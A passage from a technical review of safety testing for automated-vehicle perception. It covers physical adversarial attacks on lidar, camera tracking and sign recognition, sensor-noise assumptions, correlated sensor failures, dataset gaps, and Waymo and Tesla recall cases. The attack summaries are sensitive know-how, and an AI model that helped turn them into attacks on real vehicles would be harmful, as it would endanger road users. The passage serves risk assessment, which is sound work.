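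The attack was less convincing against a newer lidar that checks whether a returning pulse is its own. A stronger version developed for this lidar hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h. Between 20 and 30 metres it succeeded only half the time, and the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack.

An attack on camera-based detection also has to overcome tracking. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on detection alone has to succeed in 98% of 60 consecutive images to have a significant effect. They instead used a screen on the back of a car to shift its apparent position for a few images, after which the tracker continued to follow the wrong position. This worked in 79% of tests with a real vehicle. An earlier attack of the same kind had worked in 21% of digital tests but worked in none of the tests with a real vehicle.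 They showed the resulting collisions only in simulation.

### Traffic signs in production cars

Laboratory attacks have mostly failed against commercial traffic-sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues put printed patterns on stop signs and speed limit signs and drove four production cars past them at 5 mph. The patterns came from three published attacks meant to hide a sign, each computed on two publicly available networks.

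Of the 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, which both used the stop sign and the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to other networks. With only three runs per combination, however, an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of cases.

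Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. With a 90% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it would succeed in only 12% of approaches. A fake sign has to be detected only once. With a 10% chance of detection at each of those moments, it would succeed in 88% of approaches.

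Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the two successful attacks were against a car that did remember them. The attacks may transfer poorly to networks that the attacker has never seen. In either case, the success rate on a laboratory network is a poor estimate of the risk to a production car.

### Failures without an attacker

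Ordinary objects can cause failures too. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that flashing emergency lights made detections flicker in video from a Tesla Model 3's front camera. Four open-source detectors recognised a parked car with a confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but the confidence of at least three repeatedly fell below 0.4 when the lights were on. Adding a tracker did not solve the problem. The effect occurred mainly in the dark. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, so the experiment does not show that the production system has the same weakness.

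Tests of complete production systems avoid this uncertainty. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, tested whether automatic braking would stop for a pedestrian dummy at night. The institute reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see can make them harder for these systems to recognise.

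Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* describes tests in which cars approached a dummy at 25 mph under different levels of lighting. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all when the dummy wore reflective clothing. A noise model based on darkness alone would not account for this failure, and one fitted to the Forester would greatly underestimate the risk in the other two cars.

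## Measured sensor errors and the noise that tests assume

A noise model can be wrong even for the sensor it describes, because testers simplify real errors to make them easy to simulate. The table lists five common simplifications, each with an example of what it leaves out.

| Simplification | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Errors in successive frames are independent | Glare that hides a car for several seconds |
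| Errors average out to zero | A sensor that vibration has tilted slightly |
| Errors follow a bell curve (Gaussian distribution) | A reflection that makes an object vanish |
| Errors depend only on distance | Dark paint, or a car that is partly hidden |
| Camera and lidar fail separately | Fog |

The noise in Warner and colleagues' truck tests is independent from one step to the next, averages zero, follows a bell curve and depends only on distance. Delecki and colleagues decide at random whether to delete each lidar point, which assumes that errors are independent even within a single scan.

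### Short and long misses

In Innes and Ramamoorthy's example, a detector that processes 20 images a second and misses 1% of them has a 10^-40 probability of missing 20 in a row if the misses are independent. If the detector still missed 1% of images overall, but each miss continued into the next image 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.9^19, or about 0.0014. While a car stayed in view, the detector would then miss it for a second or more about once every six minutes.

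Every detector in this table misses 1% of images.

| Chance that a miss continues into the next image | Average length of a gap | Probability of missing 20 images in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.05 s | 10^-40 |
| 50% | 0.1 s | 2 × 10^-8 |
| 80% | 0.25 s | 0.00014 |
| 90% | 0.5 s | 0.0014 |
| 95% | 1 s | 0.0038 |

Persistence also changes how much a better detector helps. Halving the miss rate makes 20 independent misses in a row about a million times less likely. But if each miss still has a 90% chance of being followed by another, halving the miss rate only halves the probability of 20 in a row.

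Real detectors' misses do persist from frame to frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car in a KITTI recording that a detector had tracked for some time, then missed for three frames before finding it again. Motro and Ghosh attribute the misses to the car's distance and its black surface, which absorbs laser light. A tracker that assumes independent misses at a rate of 5% would calculate, after the third miss, only an 11% probability that the car is there. If it assumed some persistence at the same average miss rate, the probability would be 87.5%. Motro and Ghosh built a tracker that models misses as persistent, and it performed better with all three detectors they tried, which is indirect evidence that the misses of all three persist.

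Some gaps last much longer. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) shows a real pedestrian whom the detector missed until 2.5 seconds before a possible collision, and describes this as typical of longer tracks. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines very short misses, in which a detector finds an object in one image, misses it in the next and finds it again in the one after.

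Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, propose as a rough assumption that little correlation remains between images once the car has driven 10 metres, which takes about half a second at 70 km/h. This may fail when the car follows another at the same speed, because its view of that car hardly changes.

### Gap length and crashes

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how the length of gaps in detection affects driving. They connected Baidu's Apollo software to a simulator and gave it the true list of objects, from which they sometimes removed the vehicle ahead. They varied the share of time the vehicle was on the list and the average time before it appeared or disappeared, up to 10 seconds. Apollo had to follow the vehicle to a red light at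 7, 10 or 15 metres per second.

Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but no rarer above that. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much greater effect. If the gaps were short enough, Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate. The 75% threshold applies to one version of Apollo in one kind of scene, but a planner that keeps a vehicle in memory for a moment should generally handle many short gaps better than one long one.

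A pedestrian stepping into the road gave a different result. Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the detection as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, the frequent short interruptions in tracking kept Apollo from estimating the pedestrian's speed, and it did not brake. Apollo needed the speed to predict a collision because the pedestrian was not yet in its path. It could recognize the danger from the vehicle ahead by position alone, since that vehicle was already in its path.

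### Position errors

Some evidence supports the assumption of Gaussian noise. *A Spatial Calibration Method for Robust Cooperative Perception* (2023) found that the position errors of the lidar detector PointPillars were roughly Gaussian on two datasets, with larger errors along the direction of travel than sideways. Researchers also commonly assume that error grows with distance. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) assumes that a camera-based detector's error along the line of sight is proportional to distance.

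But a good fit in the middle of the curve is weak evidence of how often rare, large errors occur. If one error in 10,000 exceeded five standard deviations, a plot of the errors would look almost the same, even though such errors would be about 170 times as common as a bell curve predicts.

Reflections can cause errors of this kind. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) discusses a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar. Earlier researchers had proved its controllers safe in a simulated environment, but the real car crashed several times. Metallic surfaces had reflected laser beams away, so the surroundings appeared to have gaps. Covering the reflective surfaces greatly reduced crashes, which is strong evidence that noise missing from the simulation had caused them.

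Errors depend on more than distance. When Hanselmann and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model to a camera detector's errors, the model produced implausible speeds and did not account for surroundings such as a car park. Their own model, EMPERROR, reproduced the position and speed errors better.

Errors do not always average zero. Possenti and colleagues treat gradual shifts in calibration as a separate category of fault. If a sensor has rotated 0.2 degrees to one side, it misplaces a car 50 metres ahead by 17 centimetres. That is less than the standard deviation of sideways error in the truck tests, about 20 centimetres, but the error has the same direction in every frame.

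### Wide noise as an upper bound

Warner and colleagues acknowledge that real sensor noise is complex and skewed, but argue that their model doesn't have to match it because the model is an upper bound on the errors. A sensor that meets its specification makes errors no larger than the simulated ones, so a truck with that sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated truck.

Basing simulated noise on a specification avoids the expense of measuring a sensor, and the specification covers every sensor that meets it, whereas a measurement applies only to the hardware measured. The simulated noise can also take any size and any order, so a search could in principle find every harmful pattern of position errors.

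Considering only the size of single errors is a weakness because trackers combine many measurements, and independent errors largely cancel out. For a vehicle 10 metres ahead, the model's standard deviation along the road is 1.2 metres. Averaging over 20 frames with independent errors reduces this to 1.2/√20, or 0.27 metres.

If a sensor always places the vehicle 0.8 metres too far away, the error is well within one standard deviation in any single frame, but averaging over frames doesn't reduce it. Under the noise model, the average error would be at least this large in the same direction in only about one in 700 runs of 20 frames, and about one in 76 billion runs of 100 frames. A sensor can therefore stay within the assumed noise in every frame and still mislead the planner more than almost any random test run would. Whether 0.8 metres is enough to cause a collision depends on the planner.

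Adaptive stress testing is less affected by this problem, because its reward depends on how likely each frame's error is on its own. A sequence of twenty errors of exactly 0.8 metres has a probability density about 260 times that of a typical random sequence, because each error is smaller than one standard deviation. The search can therefore choose a constant shift without a penalty, and the truck collisions it found involved a sustained shift to the left. Those collisions remain useful examples for developers, but the 2,000 random runs without a collision provide little evidence about a truck with a biased sensor.

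The upper-bound argument also assumes that smaller errors are safer, which isn't always true. In Pham Cong and Luong's comparison, better detection made the braking decision worse in nearly half of the frames where it changed the loss.

Constant errors are also harder to detect while driving. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that checks for impossible motion. A sudden jump in an object's reported speed looks like an impossible acceleration. A constant speed error produces no acceleration, so the monitor can detect it only by predicting the object's next position and comparing that with the measured one.

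A specification that limited the constant part of the error separately would strengthen the argument. Testers could then draw one offset for each run and add independent noise to it.

Formally bounding sensor errors can take a lot of work. For satellite navigation, *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) constructs a distribution that bounds measured errors, using different curves for the centre and the tails. This method requires the measurements that Warner and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also bounds errors individually, so it would not show how long an error lasts.

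### Simulated and recorded weather

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that detection accuracy consistently rose with snow intensity in two lidar datasets recorded in real snow. Falling snow did act as noise, but vehicles also returned many more lidar points in heavier snow, and this effect was stronger. Many weather simulations treat snow as noise, which implies that heavier snow should make detection worse.

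Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a vehicle increases its surface area and scatters the laser light in all directions, whereas bare paintwork reflects much of it away from the sensor. They have not yet tested this explanation. If it is right, a simulation that only adds snowflakes to a clear-weather scan would show the opposite trend, and testers who used it to rank scenes would test the wrong ones first.

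Simulated fog depends on the choice of model. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compares a simple method based on visibility with one that calculates scattering from droplet sizes. In moderate fog, the simple method overestimated detection relative to the other, although the results were comparable. Because both methods are simulations, the comparison doesn't show which is closer to real fog.

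In fog, a lidar loses some echoes during its own signal processing. Standard processing detects peaks in the returning light and, according to *Fog-FWL* (2026), discards most of the echoes from objects in dense fog. A simulation that starts from a finished point cloud has to estimate this loss indirectly. *Fog-FWL* recorded its data in artificial fog, so its measurements may not match natural fog.

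A simulation can also resemble real data without predicting failures. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines a physical model of rain and snow with a neural network. The simulated data closely matched real lidar data on several statistical measures, and adding it to the training data improved detection. Neither result shows that a detector would miss the same cars in simulated rain as in real rain.

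The evidence for cameras is also mixed. *Adver-City* (2024), which presents a simulated dataset of bad weather, warns that current simulators cannot reproduce such conditions accurately. Dong and colleagues' synthetic weather gave results consistent with those in real bad weather, but on the Passat, real raindrops caused failures that artificial ones had not.

### Faults that affect both sensors

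Testers often count on the lidar to detect what the camera misses. If each sensor misses 1% of objects independently, both miss the same object only once in 10,000 times. With a correlation ρ between the misses and a miss rate p for each sensor, the probability is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.01, a correlation of 0.01 makes a joint miss twice as likely as it would be if misses were independent. A correlation of 0.1 makes it 11 times as likely, and a correlation of 0.6 makes it 60 times as likely.

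Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of nearly 0.6 between the errors of neural networks with different designs and separate training data. The networks classified simple images, such as handwritten characters, so the figure may not apply to driving. The correlation fell but did not disappear when each network received a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

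The errors of real camera and lidar detectors have a correlation of about 0.40, calculated from Cao and colleagues' counts on nuScenes. Much of this comes from distance, since both detectors make more errors on distant objects, but the correlation is still about 0.16 within 10 metres.

Shared weather alone can greatly increase how often both sensors miss the same car. Suppose fog is present 1% of the time, and each sensor misses half of all cars in fog and one in 1,000 otherwise. Overall, each sensor misses about 0.6% of cars. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.0036%, but the true rate is 0.25%, about 70 times higher, even with the sensors' misses independent within each weather condition. A test can reproduce this effect by first drawing the weather for the whole run, then drawing each sensor's misses from its rate for that weather.

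*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that using sensors with different physical principles reduces the influence of common causes of failure but cannot eliminate it. Possenti and colleagues add a category for interacting faults, whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Testing one sensor at a time would miss these interactions.

Assuming that systems fail independently is attractive because it greatly reduces the testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues consider a target of one fatal accident per 5 billion kilometres. If two systems failed independently and either could prevent the accident alone, testing them separately would take about 29,000 times less data than testing them together. But testers would first have to show that the correlation between the systems' failures is close to zero, which also takes a lot of data.

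### Learning the noise from data

A noise model trained on a real perception system can avoid several of these simplifications. In a 2023 study, Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings and divided the car's surroundings into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility. For each combination of zone and visibility, their model estimates how likely a miss is to follow another miss, as well as the spread of the position error and its mean, which need not be zero. Where a zone has little data, the model also uses data from neighbouring zones.

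They then tested Apollo in simulation with the learned errors of three sensor set-ups. With the camera-only errors, the car came within a metre of a pedestrian crossing the road in 99.2% of 500 runs. With the lidar-only errors, or those of all sensors together, it never came that close. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, and the researchers attribute the difference to its large position errors.

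In their 2020 study, hand-made position errors of up to 12% of the distance made little difference in a similar scene. Those errors were independent and averaged zero, so a tracker could smooth them out. The learned errors can include a constant part, which may explain the different result, but the researchers did not test the constant and random parts separately.

nuScenes is labeled only twice a second, so the learned model cannot learn how misses develop within half a second. The model also draws a new position error in each frame and leaves out phantom objects and weather. Piazzoni and colleagues note that properly validating a model based on real data would require physical tests. Comparing the simulated errors with the real ones is easier but less conclusive.

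A noise model with one-frame memory may not be enough either. Suppose a detector misses 1% of frames, with 90% of the misses isolated and the rest in runs of 100. Only about 10% of misses are followed by another miss, so the model would put the probability of 20 misses in a row at about 10^-21, when it is actually about 0.0008.

Motro and Ghosh's tracker suggests a better noise model. It gives each object a hidden state, detectable or undetectable. A detectable object can still be missed at random for one frame, while an undetectable one stays missed until its state changes. A noise model with the same structure could produce both isolated misses and long gaps.

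Possenti and colleagues provide test software that can add 41 types of camera fault, 27 types of lidar fault and 26 types of radar fault to raw sensor data, each at four severities. The software can insert faults in bursts of consecutive frames, but this does not show how often such bursts occur on the road.

Waite and colleagues use different models for different kinds of noise. A generative network can learn blur or low contrast, which change gradually. For reflected laser beams, they instead train a classifier to predict which beams will disappear, and set their readings to the maximum range.

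### Limits on sequences of misses

Instead of modelling each frame, testers can also calculate how many misses a crash requires. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, did this for a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector that runs 10 times a second. The tracker drops a vehicle after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, a crash becomes unavoidable if the car then stops braking for another five frames. Fewer than 14 misses during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames, therefore cannot cause this kind of crash.

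*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same limits of nine and five misses for a camera-based detector. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses a simpler rule, counting an error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 successive images, which cover half a second.

The limit of 14 holds whether or not the misses are independent, but Salay and colleagues assume independence to calculate how often a detector exceeds it. PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary KITTI frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. After adding margins for sampling error, Salay and colleagues calculate a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000 per approach for 14 or more misses. Nearly 90% of that probability comes from crowded scenes, mainly because the small sample of crowded frames requires a large margin.

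They concede that misses are not independent for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. The same 5.2% miss rate could arise if the detector always missed 1% of cars and missed the others 4.2% of the time. At least 1 approach in 100 would then have 14 or more misses, about 100 times the calculated limit.

Counting the misses in whole approaches avoids this assumption. It would take about 30,000 recorded approaches, none with 14 or more misses, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 approach in 10,000 has that many. The result would hold however the misses within an approach are related, as long as the recorded approaches are independent and representative of those on the road.

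## Road scenes that tests leave out

Public driving datasets do not represent the roads where automated cars operate, and most of their creators did not intend them to. A risk estimate trained on these recordings can only reflect the kinds of scene they contain. Reports from cars in public service describe some of the missing scenes.

### What the datasets contain

Most of the studies that used recorded data relied on KITTI, nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset.

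| Dataset | Places | Light and weather | Clips | Objects in the main detection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany, and its surroundings | Daylight, no rain | Single images for detection, 50 clips for tracking | Cars, pedestrians, cyclists |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | Day and night, some rain, no snow | 1,000 clips of 20 seconds | Ten types, including buses, traffic cones and construction vehicles |
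| Waymo Open (first release) | San Francisco, Mountain View and Phoenix | Day and night, mostly dry | 1,150 clips of 20 seconds | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists |

nuScenes and the first Waymo release each contain less than seven hours of driving. The creators of nuScenes also picked its clips by hand from about 15 hours of recordings, favouring busy junctions, construction sites and unusual objects. This makes the dataset more useful for testing, but the share of clips that show construction doesn't tell a tester how often a car will meet construction on the road.

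Some objects hardly appear. The labelled nuScenes clips have more than 200,000 labels for adult pedestrians and 49 for ambulances. Objects are labelled twice a second, so the ambulance labels cover about 25 seconds.

Short clips also leave out situations that develop slowly. A car at 100 km/h covers about 560 metres in a 20-second clip, so the clip may show the cones closing a freeway lane but not the first warning sign. Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset (2025) adds about 4,000 clips chosen for rare situations, but it has camera images and no lidar.

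### Why a learned risk estimate fails on unfamiliar scenes

Training adjusts a failure predictor until its scores match the outcomes in the training scenes, but it barely constrains the scores for other kinds of scenes. Two predictors can fit the same training data equally well even if one ranks a new kind of scene as the most dangerous and the other ranks it as the safest.

A closed freeway lane is an example of a scene that tests can leave out. The lane is straight and empty, and the cones are easy to see. In ordinary recordings, detectors tend to miss objects that are distant, crowded or partly hidden, and a closed lane may have none of these. A model trained on such recordings to predict missed detections would probably give the scene a low score, so testers would skip it. The labels record each cone's position but not that the row of cones closes the lane, so a detector could find every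 cone and get a perfect score while the car drives between them.

Testing the predictor on held-out clips from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because those clips are missing the same scenes. Even if the 1,000 clips were a random sample of driving, a kind of scene that makes up one clip in 100,000 would have a 99% chance of not appearing. Mixing random tests into the targeted ones protects against a bad predictor, but it doesn't help if the pool of scenes lacks the dangerous kind.

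### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. They write these reports themselves, so each one gives the company's version of events.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In the six Phoenix cases, the cars drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise. This suggests a perception failure, but road crews had planned the closures, so better map data might also have kept the cars out.

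In the other seven cases, in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, and Waymo's wording leaves open whether one or both occurred. The remedy doesn't settle the question, because Waymo changed both the recognition of construction zones and the priorities, as well as the speed near possible zones and the handling of planned closures.

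Twelve of the 13 entries come from just two days, April 19 and May 18. The cars had similar software and may have met the same closures, so the 12 failures were probably not independent. A fleet can drive for weeks without meeting a kind of scene and then fail at it several times in one day.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished updating the cars on June 29, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. An official description quoted by Wilkins mentions both "improperly recognizing" closed lanes and failing to avoid them, so it again does not separate perception failures from planning failures.

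The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 19, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents and was still working on a permanent remedy on November 30. The cars still drive on city streets.

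The June update evidently did not cover every kind of closure the cars later encountered. It is harder to tell whether the update made such failures rarer, because the published accounts don't include the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

California officials were also concerned about a Waymo car that tried to pass a police traffic break. In this manoeuvre, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The software may have failed to recognise the police car, or recognised it and treated it as a slow vehicle to overtake. Public accounts don't show which. In either case, a detector that labels the patrol car as a vehicle would pass an ordinary detection test.

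### Failures after a correct detection

Other Waymo cases are clearer, and in several of them the car had detected what mattered. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The immediate failure was the decision to continue, although the report doesn't show how well the car had judged the depth. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and restricted driving in weather that could flood roads with higher speed limits.

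US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), for a December 2025 recall, describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for such a bus but set off again too early. This suggests a fault in the driving decision, not in detecting the bus. The case is still open. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

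The second recall of November 19 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As in the Cruise bus collision, the car had perceived something and then lost sight of it. A test would need to include the officer's signal, the blocked view and the car's next move, while a test on single images would probably miss the problem. Waymo completed an update to address it on November 6.

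In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child at once and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that is correct, late detection of a visible child didn't cause the collision, but the car may still have approached too fast. Two federal agencies have opened investigations.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The cars that crashed were using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond to it. The crash descriptions alone don't identify what failed. The cameras may not have shown the hazard, or the software may have detected the poor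 visibility and kept driving anyway.

### How a low crash rate can hide untested scenes

All of this is consistent with Waymo's analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. The entries into closed lanes would not count toward that figure because they injured nobody, and the autumn incidents happened after the period it covers.

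A dangerous kind of scene can also be too rare to change the average much. Suppose a scene occurs once in 10 million miles and the car has an injury-causing crash in one of every ten such scenes. Over 271.3 million miles, this would add about three crashes to the roughly 185 that Waymo had. The crash reduction would be 81.7% instead of 82.0%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving on Safety-critical Scenarios* that company safety reports are biased because the cars drive in common, simple scenes like those in their training data. This objection is too strong for Waymo's injury-crash rate, which comes from public roads and includes crashes in unfamiliar scenes. But Waymo decides where and when its cars drive. Restricting them during heavy rain or keeping them off freeways changes how often they encounter different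 scenes without making the software better at handling floods or closed lanes. The crash rate is therefore valid only for the driving that Waymo allows.

### Choosing scenes that resemble real crashes

Recorded crashes are one source of missing scenes. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents. They discarded the unsuitable ones and extracted the paths of 385 road users from the remaining crash scenes, which numbered about 144.

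The researchers first trained a network on ordinary driving recordings to convert each road user's path into an embedding, with safe and unsafe behaviour in different regions. To label a path, they calculated a risk score for what the driver did and subtracted the score for continuing passively in the same lane. A clearly positive difference means the driver's action made the situation more dangerous. They then used the crash paths to refine the embedding.

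To create a test, the method generates 32 possible paths for another vehicle in a recorded scene. It keeps the six that come closest to the paths the tested car drove in earlier runs, then chooses the one whose embedding is nearest to known examples of unsafe behaviour. Those examples come from the ordinary recordings, so the crashes affect the choice only by reshaping the embedding.

Stoler and colleagues added this selection step to two existing methods, CAT and SEAL, which also alter another vehicle's path. They trained simulated cars on the resulting scenes and tested them in seven sets of normal, difficult and altered scenes.

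| Training scenes | Successful runs | Crashes | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash-grounded selection | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash-grounded selection | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The reported 9.2% improvement is relative. The success rate rose by 3.6 percentage points with CAT and 3.0 with SEAL. Crash rates barely changed, and nearly all the gain came from cars staying on the road. When the researchers removed the crash videos but kept the rest of the SEAL version, the success rate fell from 42.8% to 38.4%, but the crash rate stayed at 30.7%. The crash videos therefore seem to have raised the success rate without reducing crashes.

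Stoler and colleagues' method assumes that dangerous behaviour in past crashes resembles what an automated car will face. This is plausible for a driver who cuts in, but crash videos would not include a Waymo car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing. They also discarded videos with degraded perception, which probably removed some of the bad weather and darkness that a perception test needs. Their method changes how other vehicles move, not what the camera or lidar detects. A perception tester could start from its scenes but would still have to add sensor disturbances.

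### Reweighting scenes with fleet data

A company with thousands of cars can count how often each kind of scene occurs and reweight its test results to match. Reweighting helps only with kinds of scene that the tests already include.

The method also assumes that the fleet correctly recognises each scene it needs to count, which is doubtful for the scenes that cause perception failures. Suppose cars meet 100 closed lanes and recognise 95. They wrongly enter 1% of the lanes they recognise and all five of the others, or about six in total. A count based on the cars' own object lists would include only the 95 recognised closures and about one of the six entries, so the estimated number of entries would be about six times too low. Road agencies' records of planned closures would give an independent count, although they would miss emergency closures.

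Fleet data also become outdated when a company changes where its cars may drive. Waymo's cars now rarely encounter closed freeway lanes without a specialist on board. If testers weighted scenes by how often they occur now, they would give these closures almost no weight just before driverless cars return to the freeway.

### Flagging unfamiliar scenes

Testers can also look for scenes that differ from the training data, whatever their estimated risk. A common method converts every scene into an embedding z and measures its average distance to the k nearest training scenes,

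u(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖z(x) − z_i‖,

where z_1 to z_k are the embeddings of those scenes. Stoler and colleagues use a similar distance to find behaviour close to known unsafe examples, whereas here a large distance marks a scene as unfamiliar. Another method trains several failure predictors from different random starting points and flags scenes on which they disagree.

A flag for new kinds of road scenes can be useful even with many false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is of a new kind, and the flag catches 90% of these but also wrongly marks 1% of ordinary scenes. Only about 0.9% of the flagged scenes would be of a new kind, but that is about 90 times the share in the whole collection, so testers who review flagged scenes first would find new kinds much faster.

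The distance is useful only if the embedding represents what makes the scene different. Li and colleagues describe earlier work that sorts unusual driving data into levels, from faulty pixels and overexposure, through changes in weather, to situations where the danger depends on a sequence of events. An embedding trained to recognise objects may flag an overexposed image but not a closed lane, because the cones and the road are both familiar. Several predictors can also agree on a wrong answer because they learned from the same recordings.

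An unfamiliar scene can be harmless. An oddly painted van, for example, may be far from every training example and cause no trouble, so testers need a closed-loop test to find out what the car does. They shouldn't use the failure predictor to decide which scenes flagged as unfamiliar to drop, because its scores are least reliable for those scenes. It is better to reserve a fixed share of the test runs for flagged scenes and use the predictor to choose the rest. Scenes that no car has recorded have to come from other sources, such as road agencies' plans for lane closures and police procedures for stopping traffic.
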